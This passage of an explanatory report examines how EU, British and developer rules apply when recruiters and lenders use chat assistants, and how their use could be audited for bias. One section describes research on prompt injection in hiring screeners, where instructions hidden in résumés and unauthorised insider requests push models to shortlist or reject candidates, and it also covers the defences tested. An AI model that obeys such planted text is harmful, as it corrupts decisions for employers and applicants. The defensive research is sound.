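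Lenders must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system to assess creditworthiness, which most private employers do not have to do before using one in hiring. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and how people will oversee the system. A lender could complete one without running name-swap tests or comparing approval rates.

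### If the developer presents the assistant as usable for anything

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission adds that this will apply in particular where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Using a chat assistant for hiring is both, since surveys show recruiters already using ChatGPT at work.

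A provider cannot exclude hiring or lending uses through its terms of service alone if its other material promotes them. For example, a sample prompt on its website for comparing job candidates would undermine a ban on employment decisions in its terms. To rely on an exclusion, the provider would have to state it clearly and consistently in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

If the assistant counts as high-risk, the developer is the provider and has to assess it for hiring and lending. The developer would probably not have to assess the assistant's other uses in the same way. The draft limits the compliance assessment of a multi-purpose credit-scoring system to its high-risk purpose, and the same reasoning should apply here. The employer becomes a deployer. This division is practical because the developer can run thousands of tests on a product that an employer can barely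 inspect.

However, the draft also lets developers avoid testing an assistant with a realistic range of recruiters' prompts by rewriting their marketing pages and instructions to exclude hiring and lending, which costs far less. Some developers may therefore exclude these uses more consistently, while recruiters carry on using the product as before.

### Does the draft widen the law?

Business groups fear that draft EU guidelines will put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category, according to Borak (2026), *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, makes the most detailed objection. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that paragraph 12 replaces a test of what the provider intends with a test of what the system can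 do. BSA says no provider could technically block every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system, because such a system can by nature serve many purposes. It wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses.

The Act has a separate category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that such misuse becomes hard to distinguish from intended use if foreseeability can bring a use within the intended purpose.

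The Commission does not appear to have answered these objections publicly, but its draft suggests a reply. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the product and whether it limits that description consistently. It doesn't require the provider to make high-risk uses technically impossible, so BSA overstates what developers would have to do. The Act also counts advertising as evidence of intended purpose, and a developer that advertises its assistant for any task at work implicitly includes hiring.

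The Act also allows for general-purpose systems that are high-risk as sold. Article 75, as originally adopted, includes a rule for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. The rule sets out what national authorities must do when they suspect that such a system breaks the Act's requirements. It would make little sense if a general-purpose system could become high-risk only through a customer's later changes.

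Industry's objection is stronger when the developer has said nothing about hiring. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the word "deemed" suggests that the Commission would infer a purpose that nobody specified. A court could accept paragraph 12 for assistants marketed to human-resources departments and reject it for assistants whose developers merely fail to mention hiring.

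CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that a civil-society group, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, also warned that several examples in the draft could lead authorities to apply the Act inconsistently.

### If the developer consistently excludes hiring and lending

In that case the assistant is not high-risk when the employer gets it. But under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or anyone else takes over the provider's duties if they modify the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turned the assistant into its screening tool would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

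The original developer normally has to help the new provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in 2026, requires the developer to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But this doesn't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer that rules out use in hiring consistently enough to keep its system out of the high-risk class could easily meet that condition too. The employer would then have to document and test a model it knows little about, without the developer's help. Most employers would realistically have to stop using the assistant for screening or buy a dedicated tool.

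It is much less clear whether one employee's pasting counts as modifying the intended purpose. One could argue that it does, because Article 25 expressly names deployers. Deployers don't usually write a product's instructions or advertising, so on this reading they must be able to change its purpose in some other way, most obviously by using it for a new one.

An isolated use is better classed as misuse than as a change of intended purpose. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If every isolated use for an Annex III task changed the intended purpose, almost no use for such a task would count as misuse. It would also be odd to require a risk-management system, a conformity assessment and an entry in an EU database for a request that took a recruiter twenty seconds.

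An employer that gives recruiters a shared screening prompt, sets up a saved assistant called "CV ranker" or tells managers to shortlist candidates with the product has specified a new use for it, much as a provider would. Repeated use that managers know about and accept is a less clear case. The European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain these cases in more detail.

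If an isolated use is only misuse, nobody has the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The developer isn't the provider of a high-risk system, because it excluded hiring as a use. The employer hasn't become a provider, because nobody modified the system's purpose, and it has no high-risk deployer duties, because the system isn't high-risk. The applicants would have to rely on data-protection and equality law.

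### Is unapproved use under the employer's authority?

The employer can be a deployer only if it uses the system "under its authority". This is fairly easy to show when the employer has bought the assistant and given the recruiter an account, even if nobody approved using it for hiring. It is harder to show when the recruiter uses a personal account, because the employer can't choose its settings, read the chats or switch it off.

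Still, the recruiter is filling the employer's vacancy during working hours, and the employer acts on the result, which supports treating the employer as the deployer. The recruiter could be treated as the deployer instead, since the exception covers only personal, non-professional activity. But that fits the Act badly, because an individual recruiter is in no position to consult workers' representatives or assign trained staff to oversee the system.

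Data-protection law has already dealt with a similar problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, presumes in its guidelines that an organisation controls the personal data its employees process as part of its activities. An employee who uses the data for their own purposes becomes responsible instead. Our recruiter used the résumés to fill the employer's vacancy, so the employer would remain responsible under this approach. But the AI Act is worded differently, and a court might hesitate to call a company a deployer if it had banned the tool, trained its staff and checked for violations.

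The next table combines the two questions. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these cases, so the answers are interpretations of the text.

| How the recruiter uses the assistant | Developer presents it as usable for anything | Developer consistently excludes hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account, employer unaware | Developer is the provider; employer is arguably the deployer | Probably misuse, with no high-risk duties for anyone |
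| Approved account, untested purpose | Developer is the provider; employer is the deployer | Probably misuse at first; less clear once managers know and accept it |
| Shared prompt issued by the employer | Developer is the provider; employer is the deployer | Employer probably becomes the provider |

In the top-left case, the employer could have duties it does not know about. Its duty to keep logs would be of little use, because that duty covers only logs the employer controls.

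### When the duties start

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's timeline lists the missing standards as one reason for the delay. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the new date covers classification as well as the duties of providers and deployers. So neither the developer nor the employer has any duties under these rules yet.

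The duties could also start later for products already on sale, because the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date, but the postponement may have changed it. Developers often replace the model behind a chat assistant. A new model looks like a significant change, but neither the Act nor the draft guidelines settle whether it counts as one.

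The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026. It expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, but it appeared not to have done so by early December. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission also planned guidance for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain, but no draft on Article 25 seems to have appeared. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

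### Data protection and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruitment without human intervention as examples.

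A Court of Justice judgment of 7 December 2023 weakened the defence our recruiter's employer would offer, that a person chose whom to interview. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

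The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no protection. The agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the lender could have said that a person had made the decision and that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

A chat assistant's shortlist could meet the same test. Our recruiter never opened the files of the fifteen applicants left off the list, which is a clear case of relying strongly on the output. Using the list only to break a tie would be easier to defend. The analogy isn't exact, because SCHUFA was a separate company that calculated scores for lenders, whereas here the employer's own recruiter requested the list. But that should make it easier to hold the employer responsible, since it can't claim that another company wrote the question.

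The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so applicants don't have to object before it applies. An employer needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under guidelines endorsed by the European regulators, automated sifting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but an employer with twenty would struggle to argue that. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. Our recruiter's shortlist could therefore be unlawful even if the assistant was fair.

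Where an exception applies, the employer or lender must provide safeguards, including human review on request. The Court included appropriate statistical procedures and measures to prevent discriminatory effects among the safeguards needed. An organisation can hardly show that it prevents such effects without testing for them, so this is the closest EU data-protection law comes to requiring a bias audit. An employer must also carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it starts to base significant decisions on systematic profiling. In that assessment it must consider risks to applicants, but it need not calculate selection rates.

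In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how much different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. For a chat assistant, this would require running altered versions of the file through it, as in the earlier car loan example.

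Borrowers have further rights under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation and a human review. These rights apply whether or not the decision was fully automated. The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks in the assessment, so they can't ask a chat assistant to look up the applicant's posts.

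### Equality law in the EU

EU directives prohibit employment discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For services such as lending, EU-wide rules cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. As in American law, failing to audit is not in itself unlawful.

Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither EU nor British law has a four-fifths rule, so courts judge the statistics case by case. If applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that none occurred.

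A rejected applicant may struggle to find facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born software developer applied twice for a job at a German company and never got an interview. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else or on what criteria. But it added that a complete refusal to disclose information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

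In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court went further in a case about a pay system so opaque that staff couldn't tell how it calculated their wages. Once female employees had shown that women earned less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An applicant could argue that a shortlist from an unrecorded chat is just as opaque, but she would still need statistics from many applicants, and informal use of chat models rarely leaves such data.

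Collecting those statistics is harder in the EU than in the United States. The GDPR treats information about racial or ethnic origin as a special category that employers may process only on limited grounds. The AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. These rules restrict comparisons of real selection rates by race, but not name-swap tests.

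### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the GDPR's limits on automated decisions when it left the EU, then relaxed them through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to automate significant decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old requirement for an exception, such as consent, still applies, in a stricter form, to decisions based even partly on special-category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion. A recruiter who pastes in a complete résumé that mentions a disability may therefore face the stricter rule if the assistant takes the disability into account.

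The new law also defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Because the ICO applies this test to each candidate separately, our recruiter made five decisions with some human involvement and fifteen without any. The fifteen rejected applicants should have received the safeguards, but a recruiter who doesn't think the assistant decided anything is unlikely to offer them. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

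Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for discrimination by its staff in the course of their employment, whether or not it knew or approved. It can escape liability if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination, but a handbook ban that nobody enforces is unlikely to meet that standard. British equality law is therefore clearer than the AI Act about unapproved use of chat models.

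Claimants in Britain also do not have to explain why a selection method puts their group at a disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not need to show the reason. This would help applicants assessed by a chat assistant, because nobody may be able to establish why it produced its results.

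Claimants must still identify a "provision, criterion or practice", which may be difficult if a prompt was used only once. In *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a one-off decision about one person is not automatically a practice. The term implies a general way of treating similar cases. A prompt applied to all twenty applicants comes closer to that, and an instruction to reject anyone with a career gap would probably count as a criterion.

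The closest thing in British law to a duty to test for bias is the Equality Act's requirement that public bodies consider the need to eliminate discrimination in everything they do. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this requirement by using facial-recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A council that screened applicants with a chat assistant could likewise expect a court to reject the excuse that the developer would not explain the model.

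Private employers have no such duty, but British data-protection law makes voluntary audits easier by specifically allowing organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality. Lenders face more pressure because, since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to monitor whether some groups of retail customers get worse outcomes than others. A lender that monitored approvals properly might notice a disparity caused by its loan officers' use of a chat assistant, even if it did not know they were using one.

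## Who can see this use, and what could each party check?

Auditing real decisions for disparate impact requires combining the prompts, the model's answers, the model version, the applicants' race and sex, and what happened to each applicant. When recruiters and loan officers use chat assistants informally, no single party has all of these.

| Party | Prompts | Answers | Model version | Applicants' groups | Outcomes |
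|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, including hidden instructions, until deletion | Yes, until deletion | Yes | No | No |
| Employer, if the account is an approved one | What staff typed, if logging is on | Yes, if logging is on | Usually only the product name | Often, from monitoring forms | Yes |
| Employer, if the account is personal | No | No | No | Often, from monitoring forms | Yes |
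| Recruiter or loan officer | What they typed, until deletion | Yes, until deletion | Usually only the name on screen | Not reliably | For their own cases |
| Applicant | No | No | No | Their own | Their own |
| Outside auditor | Only its own test prompts | Only for its own tests | Sometimes | Chosen for invented applicants | No |

Lenders usually have less than employers, because for most consumer credit American rules stop them from asking about race.

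The developer and the employer each hold about half of the records an audit needs, and those records stay separate when a recruiter uses a personal account. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs from its consumer AI services to look for abuse. If someone signs in with a work email address, the employer that owns the address may access the account's contents. The employer has no such right if the recruiter opened the account with a private address. When a user closes an account, Microsoft deletes the data or unlinks it from the person, unless the law requires the company to keep it. A recruiter who changes jobs and closes an old account could therefore erase the only usable record before a rejected applicant sues.

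Deletion also biases the remaining record. If the recruiters with the most questionable prompts are the most likely to delete them, the remaining chats will make the practice look better than it was.

An employer that isn't told when a model is updated can't separate the results from before and after the update. Suppose an assistant selects 20% of group A over six months, with no change in the rate. It selects 19% of group B for the first four months and 14% for the last two, after an update. If each group has the same number of applicants every month, the impact ratio for the whole period is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the last two months is 0.70, which fails it.

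Even the model name on the screen may not show which model answered. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation. OpenAI kept retraining the router on users' behaviour, and a smaller model took over once someone reached a usage limit. A recruiter who asked about thirty applicants one by one could have had the last few assessed by a weaker model. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. Anthropic's safeguards caused that rerouting, so ordinary hiring questions may rarely trigger it.

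### What the developers allow

The four big developers allow their models to be used for hiring or lending decisions only if a person is involved, but they differ in how much they ask of that person.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. The 12 November 2026 version of its *Usage Policy* (dated by ConductAtlas, which publishes analyses of such documents) lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" among its high-risk uses. It also lists approving or refusing loans, setting their terms, and assessing creditworthiness for those decisions. For these uses, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that reached consumers, which arguably left out a recruiter's private shortlist.

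Our recruiter, who invited five people without opening the other fifteen files, almost certainly breaks the current rule. Summaries can also sway the decision, but a recruiter who asks only for summaries might not break it, because Anthropic exempts internal summarising and analysis that is not the final recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including in employment and credit. The previous year's *Usage policies* (2025) referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording adds other steps that materially affect a person's interests, so it seems to cover leaving someone off a shortlist. But OpenAI doesn't define human review, and our recruiter could argue that reading a list and sending five invitations isn't automation.

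Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision" in areas such as employment and finance. Microsoft's consumer terms (2026), last updated in September, likewise require "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that could affect someone's finances or job opportunities. The separate terms for consumer Copilot (Microsoft, 2025) are stricter. They limit it to personal use and describe it as "for entertainment purposes only", a phrase the company has since admitted needs updating, according to ITPro. Those terms do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version most businesses buy.

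Developers would struggle to enforce any of these rules because the review happens outside the chat. OpenAI or Google can detect a request for the best five of twenty applicants, but cannot tell whether the recruiter then opened the other fifteen files. Microsoft states that it "cannot monitor the entirety of the Services" and does not try to.

The rules do not require a recruiter to test for bias either. Microsoft's code for business customers comes closest, since it requires them to test any application they build on Microsoft's AI services "thoroughly, continuously". That duty fits a dedicated tool better than a question typed into Copilot.

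These policies alone would probably not keep an assistant out of the high-risk class under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because a developer that permits candidate screening with human review has not excluded that use.

### What developers test

Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, including loan approvals, varying the person's age, sex and race. Without added instructions, the model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Telling it not to discriminate reduced these gaps considerably. Claude 2 is now obsolete, but the same design would suit routine checks of new models.

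Anthropic's recent tests concentrate on other kinds of bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) called political even-handedness "the lens" through which the company trains and evaluates Claude for bias. In a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, Anthropic lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. That benchmark gives a model short scenarios about people and checks whether it fills gaps with stereotypes. If a scenario mentions an old man and a young one but not which of them struggled with a phone, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that they perform about as well as the company's earlier models on bias and integrity.

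A good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model is fair in hiring. A model can decline to guess who struggled with a phone and still rate one of two identical résumés half a point lower, because the hiring task requires a judgement and any answer looks legitimate.

OpenAI's research on names has mainly concerned the user's own name. It compared ChatGPT's answers across 66 tasks, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups to see whether the model treats users differently because of their names. In hiring, the user is the recruiter, so a model could treat recruiters named Emily and Lakisha alike and still rank applicants with those names differently.

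Tests built around American demographic groups can also miss groups that matter in other countries. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect, although scores for individual pairs of names could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave a résumé for an IT job that lacked two required qualifications a score of 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. A few extreme pairs can be noise, but a developer that tests only American names can't check whether these are.

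In some respects a developer is better placed than anyone to run a name-swap audit. It can test the actual chat product, with its system prompt and memory, and it knows which version answered. It can also choose realistic settings, as OpenAI did when it ran its safety tests of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those.

Such an audit still couldn't cover the instructions an employer adds, the qualifications of real applicants, or what a recruiter does with the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of a different set of tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same applies here. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* classes AI that could directly deny someone a job or financial services as a "sensitive use", but the label doesn't measure how often such AI denies them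 unfairly.

### What developers could learn from real chats

The studies of workplace use described earlier relied on automated classifiers, so researchers did not have to read anyone's messages. A developer could use the same method to count the chats in which someone submits an applicant's details and asks for a judgement. It could publish how many of these chats include a request for a score or ranking, how many include the job's requirements, and how many include names. Auditors currently have to guess these figures when they choose test prompts.

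Rare uses are hard to count accurately. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 chats ask for a judgement on an applicant, and a classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 500 chats. Only about 15% of the flagged chats would contain such a request. A second, more careful classifier could remove most of the false matches, but the developer would have to check its accuracy on human-labelled examples, perhaps chats donated by users.

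A developer could also replay the flagged chats. Software would swap an applicant's name for one associated with another group, resubmit the whole conversation to the same model version, and record only whether the answer changed. It would also have to replay the original unchanged to measure how often the answer varies by chance. This would be a name-swap audit of recruiters' real prompts, including follow-up questions and saved instructions.

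The replay would raise its own privacy problem, since the applicants never agreed to let a chatbot company reuse their résumés. Contracts with business customers may also forbid it. The replay would also miss disparate impact from neutral rules, because the developer doesn't know which groups the applicants belong to. The developer could estimate this from names, with the errors described in the lending section, but OpenAI prohibits its users from inferring sensitive attributes and might be reluctant to do so itself.

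### What an employer could do

An employer first has to find out whether staff use chat models this way. It can see from network logs which staff open ChatGPT at work, but not what they ask. SHRM reports that workers also keep unapproved AI tools on their personal phones, which those logs may miss. It also cites a 2025 survey in which only half of employees considered their employer's AI guidelines "very clear", so some recruiters may not know that they are breaking a rule.

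A direct question invites denial, but a survey can protect the person answering. Each recruiter privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise truthfully answers whether they have asked a chat assistant to judge an applicant. Nobody can tell what a single "yes" means. If *p* is the true share of users, then

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5*p*.

If 62% answer yes, *p* is 24%. The protection makes this estimate less precise. With 200 recruiters, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 38%, but an employer could still conclude that the practice is not rare.

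The employer's next step is to provide an approved account that keeps records. For each request, the employer needs the full text and attached files, the answer, the date, the model name, the saved instructions, and a number that identifies the applicant and the vacancy. An ordinary chat account may not supply all of these. An employer using a programming interface can often request a particular model version, which removes most of the doubt about unannounced updates.

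A shared prompt template comes next, but fixed wording isn't enough if any recruiter can override it. Roy and colleagues propose a design for a screening system that separates what the model should judge from who may change the rules. Applied to our recruiter's vacancy, it would work like this:

1. The system collects each application and treats its text only as evidence. A sentence in a résumé that tells the model to recommend the candidate has no authority.
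2. The application checks who is making the request and passes that person's permissions to the model separately, whatever they claim in the chat. A recruiter may ask for an assessment or an explanation, while only a designated administrator may waive a requirement.
3. The model assesses the evidence against the job's requirements, in a decision format the employer has chosen and tested.
4. The system stores the assessment, the stated reasons, the screening rules and any exception. If an administrator waives the degree requirement, the record has to show a waiver and must not credit the candidate with a degree.
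5. A person, or a rule the employer has approved, decides who progresses. The results of audits feed back into the configuration.

Roy and colleagues tested the second step because a language model receives rules, requests and résumés as one stream of text and may follow any part that sounds like an instruction. They had users without permission ask four models to waive a requirement, shortlist a candidate regardless of qualifications or reject a qualified one. They also hid instructions inside résumés. As defences, they stated the permissions explicitly and replaced the spaces in outside text with a special symbol, so that the model could distinguish that text from the employer's rules.

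Effective controls reduced the success rate of unauthorised requests by insiders from about 65% to 1%, and that of instructions hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. The defences' effectiveness varied between models. Successful attacks could also produce a decision that contradicted the model's own assessment of the applicant's qualifications, and such contradictions sometimes appeared even when the decision hadn't changed. A log that records only the yes-or-no decision would not show these contradictions.

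These permissions matter for discrimination as well as security. A manager who tells an assistant to overlook a missing qualification for one candidate changes the rule only for that person. If such favours mostly go to one group, they create a disparity that would show up in a log of exceptions but not in any test of the template.

Roy and colleagues tested how models respond to requests, but not how recruiters behave or who gets hired, so the experiments do not show that the whole design makes hiring fairer. They also stress that the surrounding software has to verify users and enforce permissions, because a prompt can only describe users and their permissions to the model.

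With these records, an employer can compare selection rates for the assistant's recommendations and for the final decisions. Someone outside the recruiting team should match the log to applicants' self-reported race and sex by applicant number. The log has to include rejected applicants, because the employer can't calculate a selection rate from a list of only the five people the assistant picked. The sample sizes worked out earlier still apply, so a small firm may wait years for a usable result from its own applicants. It would learn more from name-swap tests of its template.

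### Does a template make things worse for the employer?

A shared template and a log turn improvised use into something close to a dedicated tool. In New York City, this could require the employer to commission a yearly bias audit, and in the EU it could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The log would also give a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Because of these risks, an employer might decide it is safer not to check how its staff use the model.

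An employer that keeps no records is still liable for the shortlist, would struggle to defend it, and may already have a legal duty to keep them. Still, the legal burden is hard on a small firm that hires twice a year, and such a firm might reasonably decide not to use chat assistants for anything involving applicants.

Standardising a prompt can also harm applicants. When every recruiter writes a different prompt, some may favour a group that others disadvantage, whereas a biased template would disadvantage the same group for every vacancy. The template's bias would also be far easier to detect and correct, so a template is an improvement only if the employer tests it.

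### Would a ban work?

A ban avoids these duties if staff obey it, but experts SHRM interviewed doubt they would. Evelyn McMullen of Nucleus Research argued that "prohibition tends to breed curiosity" unless the employer also addresses why people want the tool. Others recommended training and clear rules on approved tools and permitted data.

These opinions come from people who advise on workplace technology and cite no comparison of employers with and without bans. A useful study would run the coin-toss survey before and after a ban, and at similar firms that had not introduced one. Network logs alone would be misleading, because visits to ChatGPT on office computers would fall even if every recruiter kept using it on a phone.

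A ban probably works better if the employer offers an approved way to do the same task. A recruiter with 400 applications and no help has a strong reason to break the rule and delete the chat afterwards.

### What outsiders can test without logs

Researchers can run name-swap tests and record the prompts that recruiters write for an invented vacancy, as described earlier. Both methods show how an assistant would respond to a given request, but not how often recruiters make that request or what they do with the answer.

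Researchers could also ask recruiters to donate their past chats. Microsoft, for instance, lets people export data from their accounts. Donors would probably be more careful users than average, and someone would have to remove the applicants' details first. Even a few hundred donated prompts would be better than ones researchers make up.

Outsiders can also test employers instead of models by sending matched applications to real vacancies, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. This covers the whole process, including the recruiter's judgement and any hidden use of an assistant. But if callback rates differ, the researchers cannot tell whether a person or a model caused the gap.

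The developers' terms complicate testing of the chat products themselves. Microsoft (2025) forbids bots in the consumer version of Copilot, so an auditor who followed the rules would have to type each request. At one a minute, the audit of 22,500 requests outlined earlier would take 375 hours. OpenAI bars "unsolicited safety testing" but allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", and does not explain which of the two covers a bias audit. A bias audit seems closer to evaluation, but a research group that could lose its account may want OpenAI to confirm that in writing.

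Of all the outsiders, a rejected applicant has the most at stake and the least information. In the EU and Britain, she can ask the employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which could include a stored chat from an approved account. If the recruiter used a personal account, the employer may truthfully reply that it has no record of the chat. An American applicant usually has to sue before she can demand such records, and even then the defendant's first search may miss them, as happened in the humanities grants case.
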